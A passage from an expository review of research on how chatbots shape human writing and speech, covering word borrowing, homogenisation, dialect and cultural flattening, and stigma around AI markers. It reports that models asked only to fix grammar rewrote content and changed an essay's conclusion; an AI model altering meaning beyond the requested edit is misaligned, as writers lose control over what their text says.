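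One session with an assistant left no style that a detector could find. This is useful evidence against a large, immediate effect but weak evidence against small changes in vocabulary. A detector assesses whether prose as a whole resembles a model's, so it would probably miss a student who had picked up two or three words. About 30% of the students allowed to use AI never used the account provided. Those who did use AI asked it to explain concepts more often than to write, so many of them never worked with a model's draft.

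The comparison group is also a problem because more than 80% of students at the college already used AI before the experiment. If regular use had changed how they wrote, it would have changed both groups, and the experiment could detect only the effect of one more session. Contractor and Reyes suggest that some of the text flagged in the group without AI may come from students whose natural style resembles a model's, although false alarms and forbidden use of AI are also possible.

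However, graders who didn't know which students had used AI rated the AI group's unaided essays 0.27 standard deviations higher for writing style and clarity. Contractor and Reyes attribute this to learning, since these students also did better on a test of the topic, and people write more clearly about what they understand. The ratings can't show whether the students also borrowed from the model's prose.

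In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks every day for a week, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object in three minutes. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first day, and about half of the students used it for the next five days. On day 7, and again on day 30, everyone worked without it.

During the five days, the ChatGPT group produced ideas that raters judged more novel and more useful. Most of that advantage disappeared on day 7, but the group's ideas remained more alike than the other group's. The researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. On the first day, the average similarity was 0.35 in the group that would later use ChatGPT and 0.36 in the other. On day 30, it was 0.39 and 0.33, respectively.

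If that result holds up, five short sessions affected people's unaided answers over three weeks later. I think it needs to be replicated in a larger study first.

The groups had about 30 people each, and each person's answers were used in many of the comparisons, so a few unusual participants could shift the average. The task on day 30 covered only one object, a sponge. The measure also reflects what people suggested more than how they worded it. Two students who both proposed cleaning a window would count as similar even if they chose different words.

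Neither experiment counted particular words in people's later writing. A direct test would give people an assistant that favours randomly chosen words, let them write with it for several weeks, and look for those words in what they write without it a month later. The picture game used random assignment and the ChatGPT study had a long follow-up, but no experiment described here did both.

### Why one chatbot can outweigh one speaker

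Even a small effect on each person could matter if the same source reaches many people. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 2,000 speakers, each linked to about six others, mostly close neighbours. Every speaker prefers one of two synonyms, and at the start about 10% prefer the one that the chatbot will favour. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker copies the preference of a randomly chosen contact. With a probability of 0.5%, the speaker instead picks afresh, with a 10% chance of choosing the favoured word. These resets pull the population back towards the initial 10%.

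After 100 rounds, the researchers add the source that always uses the favoured word. This source is either an ordinary speaker with six links or a hub, representing the chatbot, with links to up to 10% of the population. The simulation then runs for another 300 rounds. The hub shifts the population much further towards the favoured word than the ordinary speaker does.

Simple arithmetic shows why. In a round, each of the 2,000 speakers updates about once, so there are about 10 resets. The stubborn speaker has six contacts, each of whom copies that speaker about one time in six, which makes one copy per round. A hub linked to 200 people is one of seven contacts for each of them, so about 29 people copy it per round. If c is the number of copies per round, and if everyone's contacts were a random sample of the population, the favoured word would eventually reach this share:

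share = (c + 10 × 0.1)/(c + 10)

The table applies this formula to the paper's settings. The shares are rough estimates, not results from the simulation.

| Source that never changes its word | People linked to it | Copies per round | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speaker | 6 | 1 | 18% |
| Hub reaching 0.5% | 10 | 1.4 | 21% |
| Hub reaching 2% | 40 | 5.7 | 43% |
| Hub reaching 10% | 200 | 29 | 77% |

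The smallest hub has little advantage over an ordinary speaker in this calculation. It should have more in the simulated network, because its contacts are scattered at random and each can introduce the word to a different neighbourhood. An ordinary speaker's contacts tend to know one another and often copy a word that their group already uses.

Reach alone doesn't explain the effect, because the source must also keep its preferred words. Real chatbots adapt to their users' wording within a conversation, but the next user starts with the same underlying model. A person may pick up a word from a friend and use it in the next conversation, whereas a chatbot normally doesn't carry one user's words over to other users unless the developer trains a new model on such conversations.

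The simulation also assumes that people copy a chatbot as readily as they copy a friend, which the WildChat results give some support. Its assumption that a speaker who copies a word keeps it until the next update is much less certain, because the experiment with the chatbot followed its participants for only a few minutes after the game. If most borrowed words fade within a day or two, people would have to keep picking them up again from the chatbot, and its influence would depend on how often people talk to it as well as on how many people do.

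## Whether writers are becoming more alike

If many people pick up words from the same few chatbots, their writing may become more alike. To find out whether this is happening, researchers need a way to measure how similar different writers' texts are.

### How researchers measure variety

A common measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total. "The cat saw the dog and the dog ran off" has ten words, seven of them different, so its ratio is 0.7. For sentence structure, a program can average the distance between words that depend on each other, such as a verb and its subject. For meaning, researchers compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts.

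The first two measures describe a single text. A group's variety depends on how much scores differ between texts, so it can fall even as each text becomes richer. Suppose four colleagues write reports with average sentence lengths of 8, 14, 20 and 30 words, and readers find 18 words easiest to follow. If an assistant moves each writer halfway towards 18, the averages become 13, 16, 19 and 24. Every report becomes easier to read, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) falls from 66 to 16.5.

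In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied very short stories. Some participants wrote alone, while others could see up to five story ideas from a language model (the researchers' account in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Raters judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were more similar to one another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) describes a comparable loss of variety in argumentative essays that people wrote with a model.

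### Reddit stories, local news and scientific abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether writing outside the laboratory has become less varied. The University of Southern California study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers over 880,000 texts. Most come from three collections that begin in January 2018: 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints on arXiv.

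The researchers scored each text on four measures of vocabulary and one of sentence structure. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure across all the texts and averaged the five results. They then fitted a trend line that could jump and change slope when ChatGPT came out. They also ran the texts through Binoculars, a detector that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model, and tested whether the share of flagged texts helped predict later variance.

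| Collection | Sudden change at ChatGPT's release | Change in slope afterwards | Did AI use predict later variance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | None detected (p = 0.70) | Downward (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Reddit stories | None detected (p = 0.10) | Downward (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch news | Large fall (p < 0.001) | Downward (p = 0.049) | No (p = 0.11) |

The Scimex press summary *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) mentions a sharp drop in variability when ChatGPT appeared. The drop occurred only on Patch, and the estimate for Reddit is an increase. Patch is also the only collection in which AI use didn't predict the variance. For ChatGPT to have caused the drop, its users would have had to change the site's style within weeks of its release on 30 November 2022. A change in how Patch edited or selected articles could have had the same effect.

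The gradual decline is better supported, since it appears in all three collections. The variance of arXiv abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, and afterwards it fell almost three times as fast. The evidence linking the decline to AI use is weaker. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months of both series, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from about 60 monthly values. A model that flexible can fit chance patterns. Even a reliable prediction wouldn't prove that AI use caused the decline.

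The average scores on the five measures rose while the variance fell, so the typical text became more complex and the texts differed less in complexity. The study doesn't measure other kinds of difference, though, and two writers with distinct voices can have the same type-token ratio.

### What happens when a model rewrites a text

To isolate the effect of editing, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. The main results cover two instructions, to rephrase the text or to improve its syntax and grammar. The variance fell significantly in ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and collection, by a reported 21–50%. Because variance uses squared distances, this corresponds to a fall of about 11–29% in the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average.

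Llama's rephrasing had the largest effect, cutting the variance of the Reddit stories from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But when Llama corrected the grammar of the arXiv abstracts, their variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. So editing with a model usually reduces this kind of variety, but not always. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

In the same study, Sourati and colleagues tested whether rewriting hides an author's traits. They collected texts by people with known traits, including speeches from the US Congress, student essays and Facebook posts. They trained classifiers to predict the traits from the original texts, then tested them on rewritten versions. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both how often a classifier's labels are right and how many cases it finds. The last column shows how much of the classifier's advantage over guessing was lost after rewriting.

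| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The average drop is about six points, which is considerable given that the classifiers had only a modest advantage to begin with. Rewriting also made the classifiers more likely to mislabel authors as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic. Some authors may welcome the loss of these clues in their writing, since employers or governments can use them to profile people.

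The test may exaggerate the loss. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so some of their errors may come from the unfamiliar style of the rewritten texts. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might detect clues that these missed.

A further analysis tracked individual clues, such as the tendency of women in Congress to use more negative-emotion words than men. Rewriting reduced that difference from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. But some other associations the paper counts as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it statistically insignificant.

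### Changes in tone and meaning

Sourati and colleagues found that the rewritten texts kept their meaning. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a similarity above 0.95. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, from March 2026, compares human and model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku edited the essays under five kinds of instruction, from fixing the grammar to expanding the argument. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. Even when asked for minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. The students' own revisions typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%.

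The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary than human revisers did. The paper measures this with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use every word equally often and grows as their word frequencies differ more. Most human revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7. The models' general revisions increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, making the essays more emotional as well as more formal.

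Some edits changed the conclusion. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. An edit like this can easily pass an embedding test, because the topic and most of the content stay the same. That probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The studies also used different instructions and texts, and an edit can change the position an opinion essay takes, whereas a short story may not take one.

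The paper also includes a trial in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of this group let the model generate much of their essay, and the share of neutral essays among them was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, than in the group without AI. However, these heavy users chose to rely on the model, and people without a strong opinion may be more likely to do so. They found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the other writers did, but were about as satisfied.

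Participants who used the model little or not at all wrote essays much like those of the group without AI. This fits the Middlebury College experiment by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to AI did not make essays more alike. Only 9% of the AI users in that experiment mainly had it do the work for them.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives stronger evidence that LLMs change writing than that they make it more alike. Its two-dimensional plot of the essays' embeddings shows that all three models moved the student essays in the same direction. But if every essay moves equally far in the same direction, the distances between them don't change. In a similar plot from the trial, the heavy users' essays form a tight cluster. This suggests homogenisation more strongly, although such plots can distort distances.

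The paper's last dataset shows that models can also standardise judgments. It contains about 9,000 human-written and 9,000 model-written reviews of the same machine learning conference papers. The model-written reviews mentioned reproducibility more than twice as often and focused less on clarity. Their scores averaged 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, a difference of 0.3 rather than the full point reported in the abstract.

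### Indian writers with American suggestions

A model's style is closer to some people's writing than to others', so some groups can have to change more than others to converge on it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key.

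The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To find out whose writing had changed, the researchers compared texts written with AI in one country to texts written without it in the other. With AI, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unassisted writing, while Americans' writing moved 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indians' unassisted writing.

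Classifiers could identify which country a text came from 90.6% of the time when it was written without AI and 83.5% of the time when it was written with AI. For the emails, which rarely mentioned anything specific to a country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 55% of the writers with AI were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right almost as often. Unlike Sourati's group, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the AI-assisted texts, so the drop can't be due to an unfamiliar style.

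Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain it either, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries. The Indian writers' type-token ratio rose to the American level, so their individual texts used a wider range of words as the difference between the two countries shrank. Some details also disappeared. Without AI, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. Texts written with AI focused more on sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

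The experiment was small, with only 24 Indians in the group without AI. Its similarity test also treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each person's texts appear in many pairs, so the reported p-value makes the result look more certain than it is. With the AI's suggestions, Indians finished 35% faster and Americans 30% faster, but the Indians had to accept more suggestions to get that benefit and changed them more often.

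### Dialects

A model can also replace a dialect that the writer meant to use. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of the six models tested gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability as a continuation than "Imma stay in my room". African American English has its own grammar, as in the paper's example of a tweet containing "But I ain't doing no dishes", so a model that "corrects" it switches the writer to another variety of English.

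Training models to imitate African American English may not solve the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites research in which African American users felt alienated both when writing tools failed to recognise their dialect and when the tools tried to reproduce it. It also cites a study in which speakers of the dialect rated chatbots lower when the chatbots used more of its features. Editing tools might do better to leave the writer's dialect alone.

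### Second-language writers

Scientists who write in a second language often want their English to be less distinctive. They spend extra time reading, writing and revising, may face bias from reviewers, and have often had to pay for professional editing. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) suggests AI helps most where these burdens are greatest. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) found that stylistic differences between native and non-native authors of preprints narrowed after ChatGPT's release, and treats this as a step towards fairer access to publishing.

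*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) measured this convergence in 5.65 million papers from 2021 to 2024, all with at least one author based in a non-English-speaking country. The study used AI-associated words to identify papers probably written with AI, and compared titles and abstracts with those of American papers from the same field and year. By 2024, the AI-assisted papers had moved closer to the American papers than the others had, by about 0.4%. This is a small effect, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. It was largest for teams from a single country whose language is distant from English, and for papers in less prestigious journals.

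The result was similar when the researchers compared every paper with American papers from 2021, so it doesn't depend on Americans having adopted AI too. But embeddings reflect subject matter as well as style, and comparing papers within the same journal and year can't remove every difference in topic. Filimonovic and colleagues leave open whether the change is a form of inclusion or a deeper dependence on a single standard. It could easily be both, since an author gains if reviewers stop rejecting papers for awkward English, even if scientific writing becomes less varied.

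Much of this convergence may be older than LLMs. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals*, trained classifiers to predict an author's native language, or variety of English, from a paper's title and abstract. With eight groups, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Their better classifier was right 72.8% of the time on language technology papers from 2015 or earlier, and 63.3% on those from 2023 to 2025.

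Most of the decline in accuracy came between the first period and 2016–2022, when machine translation improved. The further fall after 2022 was not statistically significant, but with only 400 papers per period, the test could easily have missed a drop of five points. When the researchers had recent LLMs rewrite the abstracts, accuracy fell by more than it had between the periods. This suggests heavier use of LLMs could remove many of the traces that remain.

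Papers by native English speakers also became harder to tell apart. One classifier's F1 score for British English fell from 0.565 to 0.235, mostly because it mistook British papers for American ones. But not every change was towards American habits, since French, German and Italian authors began to use "the" and "a" less often, approaching the rate that had been typical of East Asian authors. Utami and Sasano suspect that writers are converging on a neutral style that LLMs favour rather than on native English.

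### Edited writing and unaided writing

The evidence supports homogenisation through AI editing and co-writing much better than homogenisation in what people write unaided. The experiments with rewritten texts and autocomplete suggestions measure the first directly. The trends on Reddit, Patch and arXiv could include both, because each month's variance covers human and model-written texts together. If a share α of the texts comes from a model, the total variance is:

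V = (1 - α) · V_human + α · V_model + α(1 - α) · d²

Here V_human and V_model are the variances within each kind of text, and d is the difference between their averages. Suppose human texts have a variance of 1, model texts have a variance of 0.5, and 30% of the texts come from a model. If the averages are equal, the total variance is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, which is 15% lower than for human texts alone. If the averages differ by 1, the last term adds 0.21 and the total rises to 1.06. So the monthly variance can rise or fall even if the way people write unaided stays the same.

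Morteza Dehghani, who supervised the Southern California study, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who don't use AI "start writing more like LLMs" because they get used to its predictable style. That may be true, but his study doesn't test it. The closest comparison is *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025), which found that convergence between groups of researchers came mainly from those who revised their papers with GPT.

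The two experiments that followed people after they stopped using AI don't settle whether writers are becoming more alike. A week after the Middlebury students' session with AI, a detector flagged their unaided writing about as often as the comparison group's. This suggests that little of the model's style remained, but it doesn't show how alike the essays were. Liu and colleagues found that students' ideas were still more alike after 30 days, but that result is mainly about ideas, not wording.

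The podcast results are good evidence that speakers adopted words such as "delve", but they don't settle the question either. As a rare word spreads, speakers at first become less alike. If 1% of speakers use a word, two speakers chosen at random differ on it about 2% of the time, and if 10% use it, they differ 18% of the time. This percentage starts to fall only after more than half of speakers use the word, and "delve" never came close to that.

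## How stigma and new expectations push back

After becoming more common, "delve" became rarer in podcasts than it probably would have been without ChatGPT. Repeated exposure can't explain that by itself. People also judge the words they pick up, and they have a reason to drop a word once it makes them seem reliant on a chatbot.

### How a word becomes a social marker

Two groups can differ for years in how often they use a word without anyone noticing. The difference starts to matter socially when people notice it, associate the word with one group and judge speakers by it. Someone who says "ain't" in a job interview may make a worse impression, even though the interviewer understands the word.

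The word "delve" went through these steps in public. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that someone had emailed him a proposal for a new project, and that he then noticed it used the word "delve", which he took as a sign of ChatGPT. Many Nigerians replied that the word is ordinary in the formal English they learn at school.

Yakura and colleagues suggest that such associations explain why speakers gave the word up. Word choice signals which groups a person belongs to and whether the person is authentic, so speakers may avoid words that sound like AI. Yakura and colleagues compare this to hypercorrection, in which people try so hard to avoid a stigmatised form that they overshoot. For example, a child corrected for saying "me and John went" may later say "between John and I", where standard English has "me". Speakers who overshot with "delve" would avoid it even where they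 would have used it before ChatGPT. Its use would then fall below the old level, rather than returning to it as it would if people had merely lost the habit. The explanation is plausible, but the podcast data do not show speakers' motives.

### Why "delve" declined

People may have begun to avoid "delve", or newer models may have stopped producing it. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tried to use timing to separate these explanations. They counted words in 1.29 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked in the first three months of 2024. From April, these words and others such as "intricate" became less frequent.

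Geng and Trotta conclude that the words' bad reputation was the main cause of the fall. In March and April, two papers listed words that revealed LLM use in peer reviews and scientific articles, and Graham's post appeared in the same period. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o, to which other researchers had attributed the fall, until May. Its effect on abstracts should have come even later, because authors need time to write and submit a paper.

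The order of events supports them, although the events are only about a month apart. But estimated LLM use in biomedical abstracts kept growing even as authors avoided the word. Authors can tell the model to leave a word out. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became rarer but didn't disappear.

Changes to the models probably explain more of the later decline in papers. When GPT-5 revises abstracts, it removes "delve" more often than it adds it, so the word would have become rarer by late 2025 even if no author had avoided it. Yakura and colleagues describe this change as OpenAI's reaction to the word's fame, but their evidence is only the models' output, so they can't tell whether OpenAI targeted the word or some other change in training made it rarer.

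Unscripted podcasts are a better test of whether people avoid words like "delve". If speakers had only stopped picking the word up from newer models, their use of it should have returned to its earlier level, but in the broad sample of podcasts it fell well below that. Speakers probably weren't copying the newer models' lower use of the word, because the words that early ChatGPT underused did not become rarer in podcasts. Avoidance is therefore the better explanation, as far as the control can be trusted so long after ChatGPT's release.

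### Famous markers and unnoticed ones

Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept becoming more common in the arXiv abstracts through 2024. Geng and Trotta suggest that this is because these words are so common that they rarely make readers suspicious, and because few people had read that they were signs of AI. The two papers that listed the declining words had 87 and 58 citations when Geng and Trotta checked, while their own earlier paper, which had flagged "significant", had 11.

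The comparison can't separate these reasons, because the publicised words were also the rare ones. A better test would track publicised and unpublicised words that were equally rare before ChatGPT and equally overused by it.

How well known a word is as a sign of AI writing also depends on the audience. "Meticulous" was on one of the two well-known lists, and the words on that list became less frequent on average in abstracts. Podcast speakers, who are less likely to have read a paper about peer review, still used "meticulous" more than expected in 2026. People can also react to a word that isn't on any list, as the raters who disliked "nuanced" seem to have done.

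People may be least likely to resist changes that make a word less common. "Is" and "are" have become steadily less frequent in arXiv abstracts, which Geng and Trotta attribute to the influence of LLMs. Readers can spot a "delve", but hardly anyone will notice that an abstract contains one fewer "is" than it would have in 2020.

### How developers remove a habit

Developers respond to some of the same complaints. For a long time ChatGPT kept using em dashes even when users asked it to stop. Altman then announced that it would stop if users banned the dash in their custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. He called this a "small-but-happy win", according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*. OpenAI's statement on Threads, which heise online's *Sam Altman* quotes, made clear that the improvement depended on such an instruction.

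Later models use fewer em dashes without any instruction. In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 that nine recent models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, and Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as the human writers did. The study comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency, which has made the articles available for download.

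OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an update in March reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" and that another update that month cut "overly declarative phrasing". The company says its changes to tone directly reflected user feedback.

A developer can also suppress a habit in one product by instructing the model to avoid it, without retraining it. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI, in its coding tool's hidden instructions for GPT-5.5, twice told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

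Avoidance and removal are partly the same process. Users come to dislike a word or punctuation mark and complain about it, and the developer then trains or instructs the model to use it less. This works best for habits that people can name.

### What readers think of an author who used AI

Avoiding a marked word protects a writer only if readers think less of people who use AI. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) tested this with 261 people in Japan in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. They used 18 texts written by GPT-4o and lightly corrected by humans, ranging from an encyclopedia entry to an encouraging letter to a friend in hospital.

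Each participant read four texts and rated the fictitious author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and how much they wanted future contact with the author. The researchers then told the participant that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted the supposed AI sentences and asked for the ratings again. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and chose the highlighted sentences at random. Since a model had actually written every text, differences in ratings between the percentages reflect what readers believed about the author.

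All five ratings fell further as the claimed share rose. The change in ratings also depended on the kind of text. The table compares the change for personal messages (a thank-you letter, the letter to the hospital and an email to an old friend) with the change for descriptive texts such as the encyclopedia entry.

| Rating of the author | Range of the scale | Personal messages compared with descriptive texts |
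|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 36 points | 2.0 points lower |
| Caring | 36 points | 3.1 points lower |
| Likability | 42 points | 3.8 points lower |
| Competence | 36 points | 1.9 points higher |

So when the text was personal, readers marked the author down for AI use much more on warmth than on ability. The overall effect of the claimed AI share is harder to work out from the published coefficients, which make most sense if the model measures that share in standard deviations. On that reading, labelling a descriptive text 100% AI lowers its author's trustworthiness score by almost ten points, or about 1.6 points per question on a seven-point scale, and labelling it 0% AI raises the score slightly.

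The participants' explanations are consistent with this. Of 929 comments, 144 questioned the author's credibility or expertise and 103 complained of too little effort. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after hearing that AI had supplied only 10% of it. Another 132 comments called the style mechanical or unnatural, and some of these readers said the disclosure had changed their impression, although the text was the same. When told no AI was involved, some readers praised the author as capable and sincere. Nakano and colleagues compare this to the premium people pay for handmade goods.

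Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were more tolerant, so the penalty might shrink as more people use these tools. The experiment may also exaggerate the penalty. Participants learned the purpose of the study halfway through and then rated the same text again, which could have encouraged them to show a reaction. Outside a laboratory, readers seldom see a percentage and highlighted sentences. They usually only suspect that a text is AI-generated, but suspicion can be enough to reduce trust. Nakano and colleagues cite research in which people trusted online profiles less when they perceived them as AI-generated.

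### Recognising AI text and accusing the wrong person

How fair such suspicions are depends on how well people recognise AI text. Most of the studies on this that Nakano and colleagues review found that people increasingly fail to tell it from human writing, even when they know a lot about LLMs. But Geng and Trotta cite a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can recognise AI text accurately. Both findings could be right if reading a lot of AI text helps people recognise it more than knowing how models work does.

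People without that experience tend to rely on one or two well-known signs, and these go out of date. In the essays that Freeburg collected, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and human authors used 3.2. If half of all text came from each, about 77% of the dashes would be the model's. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra and the human articles Druck compared it with gives only about 11%, so an em dash now suggests a human author rather than that model.

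Em dashes still make people suspect AI. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) describes how social media users accused Nike of using AI in May 2026 because a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner contained one. The post also said "This isn't just history", so the dash may not have been the only reason for the accusation, and nobody outside the company can tell from the text who wrote it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says New ChatGPT Is So Obedient* reports that many professional writers have complained of similar accusations, and that some now use fewer dashes to avoid them. These anecdotes don't show how often such accusations are false.

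Some writers refuse to adapt. In *Friends, Romans, Copy Editors — Lend Me Your Em-Dashes*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026) endorses an essay by the journalist Bobby Ghosh, who has used em dashes for forty years against the advice of editors. The editors' objections had nothing to do with AI, so the newer stigma adds to an older one in journalism.

The argument about Nigerian English shows why even a usually reliable sign of LLM use can be unfair to particular people. In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common in biomedical abstracts as Kobak and colleagues expected. If LLMs caused all of the excess, only one in 28 abstracts with the word, or about 4%, would have contained it anyway, so Graham's inference would usually have been right. But suppose one group of authors had always used the word ten times as often as average, and used LLMs no more than others did. For every 27 of the group's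 abstracts that contained "delves" because of an LLM, ten would have contained it anyway, and an accuser would be wrong about 27% of the group's abstracts with the word.

Whether Nigerian writers are such a group is unclear, because the national samples that Juzek and Ward searched were too small to reveal much about "delve". Graham's critics would have a point even if the difference were small, because someone who learned the word at school can be wrongly suspected of using AI even if the suspicion is usually right. Yakura and colleagues raise a related worry about people who write English as a second language. LLMs help them write formal English, but words such as "delve" could now make them look less skilled or too dependent on AI.

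### What now counts as polished or sincere

Before LLMs, a carefully worded message usually meant that someone had put effort into it. Now it may have taken a few seconds, so polish is weaker evidence of effort. In the Japanese experiment, 77 of the 103 complaints about effort came from readers who had been told that AI produced at least half of the text.

Workers already report changes in how they and their colleagues write. HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'* summarises a June 2026 Omni Calculator survey of 921 American workers. More than half said they had seen a colleague's personality disappear from messages. A quarter of those who use AI for such messages said their writing no longer sounded like them. Nearly one in three catch themselves writing in an "AI style" without using AI. If they are right about the cause, they have picked up the style from AI, but the survey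 measured only impressions.

The Wall Street Journal published similar stories in a 30 September 2026 report on office speech. According to Lenta.ru's *Офисные работники заговорили на языке ИИ* (2026), employees noticed themselves agreeing, flattering and drawing contrasts as chatbots do, and addressing one another as if they were writing prompts. 이 (2026), in *AI가 말하는 줄”…챗GPT 쓰더니 직장인 말투까지 변했다*, adds that people have begun to call this way of talking "LLM" or "Claude". These are anecdotes, but naming a style makes it easier to mock and avoid.

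Compliments and smooth wording may suffer most, since chatbots supply both so readily. *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) reports Altman's view that the spread of bot-like language makes some human interactions "feel very fake". In an interview with HR Brew (2026), the communication researcher Jeff Hancock warns that sloppy AI messages damage how colleagues think of one another and erode trust in ways that are easy to miss. In the same article, Matt Poepsel, a vice president at the hiring platform Predictive Index, says that AI feedback on an email tends to sidestep tension. A human adviser could draw on the relationship to help the writer raise the disagreement tactfully. If they are right, a blunter message may begin to seem more considerate than a perfectly diplomatic one, although none of these sources tested that.

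According to The Next Web (2026), arXiv now bans researchers who submit unchecked AI text, and LinkedIn says its system identifies generic content with 94% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, if one post in ten were generic and the system were wrong about 6% of posts of either kind, over a third of the posts it flagged would not be generic. A person can also write a generic post without AI.

### New markers for old ones

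Reviewers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language technology, have begun to complain about the phrase "rather than", which used to go unnoticed. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* counted its uses across 4,744 of the field's papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The phrase rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%. Over the same period, "instead of" became less common.

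Two of the researchers then read 1,000 examples without knowing where each came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. They marked almost none of the examples from 2019. In a random sample from 2026, one reader marked 11.5% and the other 8.3%. Both readers marked only 13 of the 116 examples in that sample that annoyed at least one of them. Both had expected the newer papers to annoy them, and two people can't represent a whole field.

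Even a low rate of annoyance adds up over a paper. The typical 2026 paper uses the phrase six times. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 - (1 - 0.115)^6 ≈ 0.52

About half of all papers would therefore irritate that reader at least once. The annoying uses tended to disparage the rejected alternative, or to reject one that no competent researcher would defend. The readers were also annoyed more often when authors disclaimed a stronger version of their own result, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism".

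Models started using "rather than" heavily after "delve" had gone out of fashion. When the researchers had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, slightly less than the original authors, while GPT-6 Sol used it 1.98 times. Three recent Claude models also used it far more than the original authors did. Unlike "delve", the phrase is not yet declining. Among papers with more than one version on arXiv, the latest versions contained it slightly more often than the first versions. When GPT-6 Sol revised its own papers, it used "rather than" less but "X, not Y" more.

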